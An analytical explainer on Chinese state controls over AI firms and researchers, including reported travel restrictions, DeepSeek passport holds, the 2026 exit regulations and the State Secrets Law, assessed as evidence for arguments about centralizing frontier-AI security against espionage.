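# Chinese state controls on AI developers and researchers as a model of centralized security

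## Why is China used as a test of centralized AI security?

Chinese state controls on AI developers are the laws, official orders and informal instructions through which the government and the Communist Party limit what private artificial-intelligence (AI) companies and their staff may take, sell or publish abroad. Outsiders can verify some of these controls much better than others. Beijing published outbound-investment rules on 1 June 2026, and they took effect a month later. They restrict, among other things, sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports. The travel restrictions on AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek became known only through a Bloomberg report in May 2026. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, Alexander Yen (2026) sees the rules and the travel restrictions together as a sign that China has begun to treat its best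 scientists and engineers as strategic assets.

Since 2024, several writers in the United States have argued that only a government, not private companies, can keep the most capable AI away from foreign spies. The argument predates most of China's controls, and no Western government has fully put it into practice. China probably comes closer than any other country with a competitive AI industry, so it is the obvious place to look for evidence. That evidence is hard to interpret, because states and companies seldom announce that their secrets have been stolen. A year without reported thefts may mean good security or a theft that nobody noticed.

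### What an AI developer has to protect

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did much to start the security debate with his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he calls a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". One successful theft is enough, and the owner still has the original afterwards. In *AI 2027*, a fictional month-by-month forecast by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), Chinese intelligence officers plan such a theft. They assume they will get only one chance, because the American company will notice and tighten its security. In the same story, low-level poaching of technical secrets goes on all the time.

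Those secrets are part of a developer's know-how, which is what its staff know about building models, including skills and failed attempts that nobody has written down. Know-how mostly moves between labs when staff do. jhallard, a former engineer at a leading lab, writes in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026) that no lab has a fixed recipe for a good model and that a handful of researchers can make the difference between leading and trailing. His example is Meta, which hired top researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on enormous pay packages and still did not regain a place among the leaders. Aschenbrenner worries more about staff talking, because he thinks they could pass many key technical secrets to a competitor in a short conversation.

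The two accounts imply different risks for a government that wants to keep know-how at home. If a conversation is enough to transfer it, even a week at a foreign conference is a risk. If the transfer takes a working team, one person leaving does little harm, and the government needs to prevent groups from emigrating. Both accounts are likely partly true, because a researcher can explain a single trick in a sentence but not the judgement needed to run a huge training project.

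Weights also lose value quickly. A government that forces a lab to hand over its current model has, in jhallard's words, "a depreciating asset" that falls behind the best private systems within a quarter. This makes unreleased models especially valuable, because outsiders can neither use them nor prepare for what they can do. The loss of user data harms the people it describes and also helps a competitor, since developers train their next models on users' preferences and corrections.

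Model weights are a less valuable target for theft in China than one would expect from this list, because many of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Developers of these models still have know-how, unreleased models and user data to protect.

### Three degrees of state control

In a centralized security model, the state rather than each company decides who may access, move, fund or release frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Governments can partly adopt this model without owning the companies or their systems.

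The mildest degree of centralization is rules for private firms. A legislature or ministry sets duties that apply to everyone, such as reporting safety tests or applying for an export licence, and each company makes its own decisions within them. Under state direction of private firms, the owners keep their shares but officials decide individual cases, such as whether a sale goes ahead or an engineer may fly to Singapore. Under state ownership, the government runs the laboratory and employs the researchers.

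The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) places the United States on a similar scale, which runs from official visibility into labs' work, through conditional permission and joint operation, to outright seizure. For China it prefers the term "state steering". Beijing has little need to take over AI companies because it already has Party channels inside them, cybersecurity reviews, data rules, compulsory registration of models and influence over who gets computing power. Taking them over also risks what the Cairo Review calls a paradox of control. The best labs depend on engineers who want autonomy and contact with researchers elsewhere, so a lab that answers mainly to officials could fall behind however much state computing power it receives.

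The United States also exercises some state control over AI, so comparing it with China means comparing less state direction with more. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered that no foreign national should have access to Fable and Mythos, the most advanced models of the American company Anthropic. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for every user, according to a Reuters story published in The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Washington has since lifted the controls on Fable.

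### The firms and the agencies

Six companies come up repeatedly in accounts of the Chinese controls:

- DeepSeek, a start-up whose R1 model of 2025 opened foreign markets to Chinese AI.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group, which makes the Qwen models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, whose Doubao is one of the most widely used AI models in China.
- Moonshot, the start-up that makes the Kimi models.
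- Z.ai, a start-up whose GLM-5.2 model came close to the leading American systems in mid-2026 at a fraction of the cost.
- Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders that moved abroad and agreed to a US$2 billion takeover by Meta.

Four state bodies carry out most of these controls. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet, AI services, and transfers of data abroad. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, ordered Meta in April 2026 to unwind its purchase of Manus. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, spies abroad and hunts foreign spies in China.

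### Where Chinese models stood at the end of 2026

Estimates of how far China trails the United States run from about three months to about eight. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that combines many benchmark results. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a score that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind, so China led in open-weight models by roughly three months.

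The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put the gap between Chinese and American models at about eight months when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Abilities also differ by field. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack skills, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. These figures don't contradict one another, because they concern different models, tests and months. They also exclude anything the labs haven't made public.

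*Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers with highly capable systems, enough to make Chinese labs worth spying on. But a rival gains less by stealing from a follower than from the leader, and less still if the follower publishes its weights. A small number of known thefts from Chinese labs would therefore not by itself show that the controls work.

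### The case for centralizing

Aschenbrenner was writing about American labs, which he thought were nowhere near ready to stop theft by China's Ministry of State Security. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers. He favoured the state because it has powers that companies lack. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centres like military bases and call on agencies that know how other states attack. He cited an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably steal the model weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, and that only something close to a government project would bring the odds down to single digits. This estimate is one person's guess, given without any working.

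The measures he lists include data centres with no outside network connection, research only in rooms built for classified work, strict limits on who knows what, constant monitoring and "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The reports from China are so relevant because the proposal itself would limit researchers' movement. He writes in a later chapter, *IV. The Project*, that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". He does not insist on state ownership. The labs might work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or merge more or less voluntarily, which would amount to a strong form of state direction.

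Aschenbrenner has an answer to the objection that all this would slow research. He argues that a measure that slows one lab by 10% puts it at a disadvantage against its competitors, but if every lab adopts the measure, the country keeps 90% of its progress as a lead over its rivals. Otherwise, he argues, it would keep no lead because everything leaks. The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that everything leaks. Suppose a country's lead is its speed of progress multiplied by the share that stays secret. If only a fifth leaks without controls, the country keeps 80%, and controls that slow research by 10% increase its lead only if they cut the leak to below about a ninth (0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8). The argument therefore depends on how much controls slow research and how much leakage they stop, and Aschenbrenner doesn't have good evidence for either.

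He concedes that the government's own record on security is imperfect, and his list of successful spying operations supports this. It includes two against governments, the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the United States and the penetration of a state atomic weapons programme whose computers had no outside connection.

Other papers discuss the case for centralization more cautiously. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of companies and allied governments. It predicts that this would protect much better against state espionage, but would also add bureaucracy and reduce the field from perhaps four leading projects to one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, warns that even a national project would not be easy to secure.

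Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine a Chinese version of centralized AI security. In their scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to nationalize AI research. Over the following year, the best researchers merge into a collective led by "DeepCent", a fictional company, and China builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a vast data centre and secure housing where the researchers will eventually live. In February 2027, China steals the weights of the leading American model. The United States responds with cyberattacks, which do little damage because the zone has cut its outside connections and divided its work into sealed compartments. Centralization therefore protects China mainly against sabotage in the scenario, which includes no case of China keeping a secret that a foreign service is trying to steal.

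### The case against copying China

Yen, a doctoral researcher in international relations at Oxford, accepts that China's restrictions may help it keep key people, but he opposes copying them in open countries. He argues that the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia became scientific centres because talented people could come, collaborate and leave, and that turning these countries into "gilded cages" would throw that advantage away. He points to Song-Chun Zhu, who left a Californian university for Beijing in 2020. China offered Zhu a lavishly funded institute, while in America his ideas had become marginal and his identity had drawn suspicion. Yen would rather compete with research money and, where the public has paid for someone's training, ask for cooling-off periods, repayment clauses or reports on later jobs. These measures count as rules rather than direction on the scale above.

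jhallard worries about the people who stay at a lab, rather than about recruitment as Yen does. In his thought experiment, the American government forces a lab to change a model. Staff stop working late, document more to protect themselves and communicate more formally. Then a few key people resign, and the government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier. Part of this depends on American conditions, since the researchers can easily move to a competitor. But even a state that stops researchers from leaving the country can't make them enthusiastic about their work.

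A third objection is that, even if security matters, centralization may not improve it. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought considers moving all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, into one project. There would be fewer security systems to break and more money to defend them. But a single project would also attract stronger and earlier attacks, and a government could instead impose high security standards on several companies. Forethought is unsure which effect would be larger. It tentatively concludes that centralization would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate power.

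### Which claims Chinese experience can check

In 2026 China has several private developers competing under state direction rather than a single national project, so it can't show whether such a project would be safer. Its system is closer to Forethought's alternative of common standards for many companies than to the sealed zone in *AI 2027*. That scenario was wrong, or at least early, about nationalization, but it did well in predicting how far China would trail the United States. It put China about six months behind in mid-2026, which is in the middle of the later estimates.

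Aschenbrenner's belief that a state can impose vetting and restrict movement in a private industry can be checked fairly directly against published law and reports of how officials apply it. His belief that such measures stop theft is much harder to test, because known leaks give only a lower limit on the real number. The harm to research should show up in the gap between Chinese and American models, but China's shortage of advanced chips also affects that gap, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

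The effect on recruitment that Yen claims would probably take years to show in where researchers choose to work. A little early evidence goes against jhallard's prediction of a slowdown. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3, which Moonshot was promoting in July 2026, came out 95 days behind the American frontier, and its successor came out 64 days behind in November. But this evidence is limited to two releases from one company, both within months of the first reports of wider travel restrictions. Yen names Alibaba and DeepSeek as subject to those restrictions, but not Moonshot.

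## What travel restrictions have been reported?

Almost everything publicly known about the travel restrictions on Chinese AI staff comes from four news reports, all of which rely on anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal published the first on 28 February 2025. The Information published *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* in March 2025. Bloomberg published the other two, on 26 May and 28 September 2026.

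The reports describe different kinds of control, which later accounts tend to mix up. A person who is advised not to travel can still choose to go. A person who needs travel approval must get permission before each trip abroad, and officials may grant it readily or hardly ever. An exit ban officially forbids a named person from leaving China.

| Report | Who is covered | Kind of control | Who decides | Sources |
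| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wall Street Journal, February 2025 | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers, and executives in other sensitive industries | Advice against visiting the US and its allies, plus a duty to report on trips | The traveller, under official pressure | People familiar with the matter |
| The Information, March 2025 | Some of DeepSeek's research and development staff | No free travel abroad; the parent company holds passports | Company executives; the state's part is unclear | Three people familiar with the company |
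| Bloomberg, May 2026 | Founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Travel approval | Unnamed "relevant authorities" | People familiar with the matter |
| Bloomberg, September 2026 | Also the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Travel approval, even for short trips | Unnamed government agencies | People familiar with the matter, two of them on notices already given |

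### Advice to avoid the United States

The Journal's report came a month after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI. According to Timsina's (2025) summary of the report for Reuters, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, the authorities were telling top AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. They were also discouraging executives in AI, robotics and similar industries from visiting the US or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, once home, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met. According to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*, the warnings came from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang province, and there was no official ban.

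The debriefing gives the warning more force, because travellers who will have to name their contacts will probably be more careful about what they say to those contacts. But the authorities learn about a careless conversation only afterwards, if at all.

Officials reportedly feared that travellers would give away confidential information about China's progress, and that another government would detain an executive as a bargaining chip, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request during the first Trump administration. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* lists a third fear from the Journal's report, that American companies might acquire valuable technology.

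Fear of detention explains the choice of countries better than fear of leaks. A researcher can give away a secret as easily in Kuala Lumpur as in Paris, but an American ally is much more likely to arrest someone on Washington's behalf. This first set of warnings may therefore have been as much about protecting executives from arrest as about protecting secrets.

The Journal gave two examples. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The unnamed founder of another major AI start-up cancelled a trip to the United States in 2024 after instructions from Beijing. Liang may have had other reasons for declining, so his case is weak evidence. The second case is stronger, and "advice" does not describe it well. If Beijing instructed the founder not to go and he obeyed, the instruction had the same effect as a ban on that trip.

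Neither the White House nor China's State Council Information Office immediately answered Reuters's request for comment.

### The DeepSeek passports

The Information reported, citing three people familiar with the company, that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some staff who worked on AI models from travelling abroad freely in the previous few weeks. Two other people said the government of Zhejiang, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders in person.

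Other outlets picked up the detail about the passports. NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, was holding key employees' passports so that they could not leave the country without approval. It gave leaks of sensitive information and the departure of key staff as the reasons. Firstpost, another Indian outlet, reported that the purpose was to protect information that could amount to "trade secrets or even state secrets".

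Holding employees' passports is crude, but it requires no border officers or legal order. An employee without a passport can't board an international flight, even with a legal right to travel. Holding passports also prevents both emigration and short trips, which the February 2025 advice did not.

It is still unclear whether the firm or the state was behind the travel restrictions. The Information reported that company executives imposed them, and linked the provincial government only to the screening of investors. The Decoder said the origin of the restrictions was unconfirmed. Some retellings went beyond this evidence. ForkLog's *Chinese Authorities Impose Restrictions on DeepSeek Employees* attributed the restrictions to the state and said High-Flyer had been "compelled" to store the documents.

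Official pressure is plausible. The Journal had reported warnings from Zhejiang officials weeks earlier, and a hedge fund would not normally worry about state secrets unless someone had raised the subject. But DeepSeek also had a commercial motive, because it had just become famous and its competitors would have liked to hire its engineers.

Whether DeepSeek's executives acted on their own or on officials' instructions matters to the argument for centralization, because Aschenbrenner believes that companies lack the powers that serious security requires. If the executives acted on their own, a private firm adopted one of the harshest measures in this chronology without a state order. If officials told them to, the case is an early example of the state directing a private firm through its managers, without a written record that outsiders could find.

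The number of people affected is also unknown. The Decoder put DeepSeek's workforce at about 130 and High-Flyer's at about 200. The restrictions covered only some of the research and development staff, so they probably affected a few dozen people, and at most somewhat more than a hundred.

### Travel approval at private firms

Fourteen months later, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that government agencies themselves had begun to restrict travel by people who did advanced AI work and whom they considered strategically important. These people needed approval from the "relevant authorities" before going abroad. Bloomberg named Alibaba and DeepSeek as examples of the firms concerned and said the aim was to safeguard China's technology and catch up with the United States.

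InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian article which quotes Bloomberg's later story at length, dates the restrictions to the beginning of 2026. The approval requirement had therefore probably been in force for some months before anyone outside China wrote about it.

In early 2025, according to the Journal, executives could still decide to travel as long as they told the authorities, but in 2026 they needed an official's approval. The earlier advice also concerned travel to the United States and its allies, while Bloomberg described an approval requirement for overseas travel in general. The broader restriction fits a concern about leaks and emigration better than one about arrests.

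Nusca (2026), in the Fortune newsletter *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, reports that the restrictions cover founders, researchers and executives, but that it is not publicly known whether officials select them by seniority or by role. The heise article *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* also describes the extent of the measures within the industry as unclear. The accounts do not specify which agencies decide, how long a decision takes or how often permission is refused.

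The requirement's effect depends mostly on how often officials refuse applications, which Bloomberg's description does not make clear. If they approve nearly all of them within a few days, the requirement is mainly a way to keep track of people and does little to hinder research. If they refuse most of them, it is effectively an exit ban.

Nusca reports that the government stopped the founders of Manus from leaving the country during its dispute with Meta. This is the only clear exit ban in these accounts. It applied to named people in a particular case, so it is little evidence of how officials treat an Alibaba researcher who wants to attend a conference.

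Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's May report, according to the agency's brief in The Standard, *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. This means only that Reuters could not quickly find its own sources, so it isn't evidence that Bloomberg was wrong.

### Spouses and children

The most recent expansion of the restrictions reported by early December 2026 covers families. Bloomberg's September story, as quoted by InternetUA, said that spouses, children and other close relatives of certain AI and chip executives whose work the state considers critical to national security now needed Beijing's permission to go abroad, even briefly. Two sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement.

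*怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, reports that the measures do not forbid all travel by the specialists or their families, and that it is unclear whether the relatives of every restricted person face the same rule. Beijing plans to restrict more people over time. The article also notes that there is no evidence that the Manus affair directly caused the new restrictions, although it had made officials more anxious about losing technology and talent, according to InternetUA.

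The family rule would make sense as a measure against emigration. A researcher on a business trip has a strong reason to come back if her husband and children are still in Hangzhou, and officials get a warning if the whole family applies to travel at once. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, also for Newtalk, writes that, according to officials, the aim is to stop core staff or their relatives from becoming a channel for technology leaks. The article also reports speculation that the authorities cite personal safety but really want to prevent whole families from fleeing. It names no source for either claim.

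Some accounts tie the family rule to the exit regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes these as including exit bans on people who endanger industrial or technological security. The regulations are published law, while the family rule comes from an anonymous report. The regulations also don't fully match the rule. As 黃 summarises them, this kind of ban applies to citizens who have broken rules on export control or technology transfer, so it presumably would not cover the ten-year-old daughter of a chip executive.

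*中國收緊AI人才出境管控 涉密人員家屬出境須審批* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language daily 星島日報 (Sing Tao), quotes an unnamed executive at a well-known AI chip company in mainland China. He said that the company's secrets-related personnel, meaning people whose posts give them access to state secrets, had faced exit restrictions for several years. He was subject to them himself and needed strict approval even for a trip to Hong Kong. His wife and children could still travel, he said, and his children could apply to study abroad in the normal way.

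The executive's account partly supports Bloomberg's report and partly qualifies it. He belongs to the group whose families Bloomberg mentioned, but the family rule had not reached him by the end of September. This doesn't contradict Bloomberg, which wrote only of certain executives, but it suggests that the rule was far from universal in the chip industry and that some of the people it is meant for had not yet heard of it.

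### How good the evidence is

The Journal, The Information and Bloomberg, presumably using different sources, described both the state and the industry moving toward tighter travel restrictions over nineteen months, so the restrictions are unlikely to be an invention. The particular details are much less well confirmed, because each outlet reported something different. Only The Information reported first-hand on the passports, and only Bloomberg on the approval requirement for families.

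Korean, Taiwanese, Ukrainian and German outlets all covered Bloomberg's stories about the restrictions, but nearly all of them relied on Bloomberg alone, so the large number of articles can make it seem that there is more evidence than there is. The only additional witness in their coverage is the chip executive, who is also anonymous.

None of these accounts quotes a named official or employee confirming the restrictions, and none reproduces a written order. Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot had commented publicly by the evening of the May report, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. A Chinese company would be expected to stay silent whether or not the report was true, so their silence is hardly evidence either way.

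The same article adds errors to the record. It places the DeepSeek case "earlier this year", which would mean March 2026, but also dates it to shortly after the release of R1, which was in January 2025. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* was already covering the passports a month after the Paris summit of February 2025. The Next Web also writes that top researchers across private firms are being asked to hand their passports to their employers, whereas Bloomberg had described an approval requirement.

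AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* claims that Bloomberg traced an earlier, softer version of the controls to December 2025, when High-Flyer informally held the passports of some DeepSeek executives. This claim is doubtful because Nusca and The Next Web summarise the same Bloomberg report without mentioning it, and it looks like the March 2025 story with the wrong date and job titles.

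The wrong dates make China appear to have gone from controlling one company's passports to requiring approval across the industry in about two months, or at most five. The two reports were fourteen months apart, and the approval requirement probably began nine or ten months after the passport case. That looks more like officials gradually extending a practice they already knew than like panic.

Nobody has published a total for the number of people affected. The Next Web describes a population growing from a handful of DeepSeek staff to several thousand researchers, but it gives no source, and the number seems to describe the industry's research workforce rather than any known list of restricted people. Bloomberg's reporting suggests a smaller group. It referred to top professionals whom the state considers strategically important and, in September, to several people who had received notice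 about their families. The true number could be in the dozens or the thousands.

The best-supported claim is that since early 2026, some leading AI specialists at private Chinese firms have needed official permission to go abroad. The DeepSeek restrictions are about as well supported, though the evidence on who ordered them is weaker. The family rule probably applies to a few households.

### What is new about covering private staff

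China restricted the travel of other groups long before it restricted AI researchers. 헤럴드경제's *기술유출 막겠다고 이 정도까지?* (2026), from a Korean business daily, reports that researchers at leading universities, nuclear scientists and executives of state-owned companies have needed approval to travel for years. Nusca mentions passport holds on academics, public-sector employees and state-firm executives, so that practice did not begin with AI either. Older restrictions also covered some relatives, although the accounts differ on how common this was. 헤럴드경제 writes as if they covered families generally, while 吳 limits this to some cases.

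For most of these older groups, the state was the employer or the owner. Physicists who joined a nuclear weapons institute knew what sort of job they were taking, and their employer already controlled their housing, promotion and security clearance, so it could easily control their passports too. Anyone who didn't want a job with that restriction could, at least in principle, choose another career.

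Much of China's AI elite emerged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, mostly at technology giants or private start-ups, according to Bloomberg, as quoted by InternetUA. Travel restrictions based on public employment would miss nearly all of them. Bloomberg reports that the state now treats these engineers as strategic assets and selects them for restrictions based on the importance of their work, regardless of who employs them.

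When the state selects people by strategic value rather than by post, success can bring them under the restrictions. DeepSeek's engineers had much the same jobs in December 2024 as in March 2025, but in between their model became famous and some of them lost the freedom to travel. The state has published no criteria, so a young researcher can't look up which projects or positions put someone on the list, or how to get off it. Bloomberg expects this to push some engineers to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave.

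The chip executive's account suggests that the recent restrictions are slightly less of a break with the past than they appear. His company had restricted staff travel years before Bloomberg's reports, citing the usual reason, access to state secrets. 星島日報 doesn't specify whether the company is private. If it is, the older system already covered private firms that handled classified work.

The state-secrets ground is harder to apply to a company like DeepSeek. Its models are open-weight, and many of its researchers may never have seen a classified document. Their know-how isn't automatically a state secret, even if foreign competitors want it. Officials who choose people by strategic value can restrict them anyway, but their authority to do so is less clear than it is with a nuclear scientist.

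## What law lets the state stop a researcher leaving?

Chinese law gives officials two main ways to keep a researcher in the country. A government department can ban her by name from leaving, under the Exit and Entry Administration Law or a State Council regulation that took effect in September 2026. If her job gives her access to state secrets, the State Secrets Law requires her to get approval before each trip abroad. The travel approval that Bloomberg reported at private AI firms doesn't fit either well, since many of the people it covers probably aren't under an exit ban and don't have jobs with access to state secrets.

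### The national-security ground

Chinese citizens no longer need an exit visa to go abroad. *Exit regulation in the People's Republic of China* (Song, 2022) describes the present rules as the result of a gradual relaxation that began in the late 1970s. The main statute is the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 1 July 2013. Article 3 protects citizens' lawful rights to leave and enter, so by default someone with a valid passport may leave.

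Article 12 lists six exceptions, four of which are fairly concrete in China Daily's English text, *Exit-Entry Administration Law of the People's Republic of China* (2012). These four cover people who lack valid documents or evade inspection, criminal suspects and people still serving a sentence, people whom a court has told to stay because of a civil case, and people still under a ban for earlier border or immigration offences. Courts restrict travel on a large scale for reasons unrelated to technology. According to Song, they restricted the travel of 34,000 people in the three years before March 2019 for not complying with judgments against them.

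The exception most relevant to AI researchers lets a department of the State Council, China's cabinet, forbid a citizen to leave on the ground that national security or interests may suffer. The department doesn't have to show that the citizen has broken a rule or intends to, and Article 12 puts no limit on how long the ban lasts. An engineer could be barred from leaving just for knowing a great deal about an unreleased model. The authorities can also refuse her a passport on a similar ground under the Passport Law of 2006.

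Article 12 ends with an open category covering any other circumstances provided for in laws and administrative regulations. The State Council used this category to add new grounds in 2026. According to Song, 178 Chinese laws contain some provision on exit restrictions.

### What the 2026 provisions added

A State Council meeting approved the new provisions on 29 June 2026 and Premier Li Qiang signed them on 22 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The government published them on 31 July, and they took effect on 15 September. Much of the text deals with travellers' safety, foreign visitors and visa agencies, but Article 4 covers exit bans. The table lists its three grounds, as given in the bilingual text of Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), alongside the older national-security ground.

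| Ground for an exit ban | Who decides | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National security or interests may suffer (2013 law, Article 12) | A State Council department | No limit given |
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally (2026, Article 4) | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security or interests (2026, Article 4) | A State Council department, or the home province's government once an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after return to China |
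| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security (2026, Article 4) | MOFCOM or another State Council department | No limit given |

The ground aimed at people who work with technology is a breach of export rules. Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that this ground has no fixed time limit. It is also loosely worded, since it requires only a possible danger to industrial or technological security, and its list of rules that a person might break ends in "or other regulations". Officials can use the ground for border offences only after someone has served a period of detention, but Article 4 requires no earlier penalty for an export breach. MOFCOM can apparently decide by itself both that an engineer broke the rules and that she may not leave the country.

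Lawyers disagree about how far Article 4 goes. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that the export ground applies only to someone who has committed a violation, and that officials may not stop a person solely because of her occupation or employer. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese export-control centre, reads the article as a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security might be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. It links this reading to the reported March 2026 ban on the chief executive of Manus. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the dispute makes little practical difference because the 2013 law already allows a ban on someone who has broken no rule. The Manus ban came months before the provisions existed, so officials evidently didn't need them to stop a technology executive.

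The State Council's power to create such grounds is also in some doubt. Song cites another legal scholar, Chen, who argues that an exit ban restricts personal liberty, and that China's Legislation Law reserves such restrictions for the national legislature. In a question-and-answer text that Zhitongcaijing (2026) carried in translation, officials respond by citing the authorization in the Exit and Entry Administration Law, which does mention administrative regulations. Chinese courts can't strike down a State Council regulation in any case, so Chen's objection is of little use to a traveller.

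Article 6 of the provisions newly requires the authority that imposes an exit ban to tell the researcher in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how she can challenge it. The authority may withhold this notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. The requirement is probably a real improvement for most travellers. But the exception could easily leave AI researchers without notice, since officials would presumably justify nearly any ban on them on national security grounds.

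In the same question-and-answer text, officials said the stricter exit rules were a response to cross-border gambling, telephone fraud and the illegal transfer of technology by people who had gone abroad. A week before the provisions took effect, the CAC tried to calm public worries with an online post. It said the new rules were aimed at those who break the law across borders and not at members of the public making lawful trips, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026). That is probably true of the great majority of travellers, but Article 4 gives the CAC no special role in deciding on exit bans, and its post doesn't bind the departments that do decide.

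Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thinks the provisions give the state broad powers. The security and criminal activities they cover "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", he told AFP in a story run by The New Indian Express, and outsiders will learn how officials use these powers only from actual cases. In the same story, Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University saw the provisions as a message that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. If Loh is right, vague wording helps the state, because researchers who can't tell what is prohibited will avoid anything that might be.

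### How work becomes a state secret

The State Secrets Law dates from 1988. The legislature revised it in February 2024, with effect from 1 May, and kept the original broad definition of a state secret, according to WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024). However, information is a state secret only if it bears on national security and interests, has been classified through a legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a limited time. It can concern science and technology, according to the English text in LexisNexis' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). State secrets are classified as top secret, secret or confidential.

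The national secrets administration, usually with the ministry concerned, lists the kinds of matter that count as secret in each field. When an employee handles something on a list, they propose its level of secrecy, how long it should stay secret and who may know it. The head of the organization, or someone the head has appointed, then approves the proposal. The law normally allows up to 30 years for top secrets, 20 for the middle level and 10 for the lowest.

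A company can't classify material as secret on its own initiative. Central and provincial bodies can classify at every level and authorize others to do so, while bodies in larger cities can classify at the two lower levels. Under the implementing regulations of July 2024, an authorization must be in writing and the recipient can't pass it on. If an organization without classification authority produces material it thinks should be secret, it must protect the material provisionally and refer the question to a higher authority.

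A private AI lab could come under the law in several ways. A ministry or the military could hire it for classified work under a secrecy agreement. Anything the lab derived from the classified material would have the same classification. The lab could also develop a method that matches an entry on one of the lists and refer the method to the authorities. Firms that build classified computer systems or do weapons research also need a formal qualification, and may normally assign only Chinese nationals to the work.

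There is no public sign that officials have classified ordinary model development at DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other private lab. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the law mainly affects government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, which would leave out a lab with purely commercial products. But the lack of public signs is weak evidence, because the law requires the lists of what counts as secret to be published only "within the relevant scope", and outsiders might not know about an entry on training methods. Officials could hardly treat weights that anyone can download as secret, but they could classify an unreleased model or the way a lab trained it.

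### What secrets-related personnel must do

The law's travel rules apply to people whose posts involve state secrets. An employer that handles state secrets must identify these posts, vet candidates for them and reject those who fail. The law classifies the people who hold these posts as core, important or general secrets-related personnel. All of them go through secrecy training and sign a pledge.

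Such an employee needs approval before traveling abroad. Her employer's personnel department and secrecy office give their opinions, and then whoever has authority over personnel and foreign travel for that organization decides. The authorities must refuse if they believe the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. She must take secrecy training before she leaves and report promptly on what happens abroad. The Wall Street Journal's account of AI executives who had to report their plans and contacts in early 2025 closely resembles this procedure, so officials may have borrowed the procedure for people the law doesn't cover.

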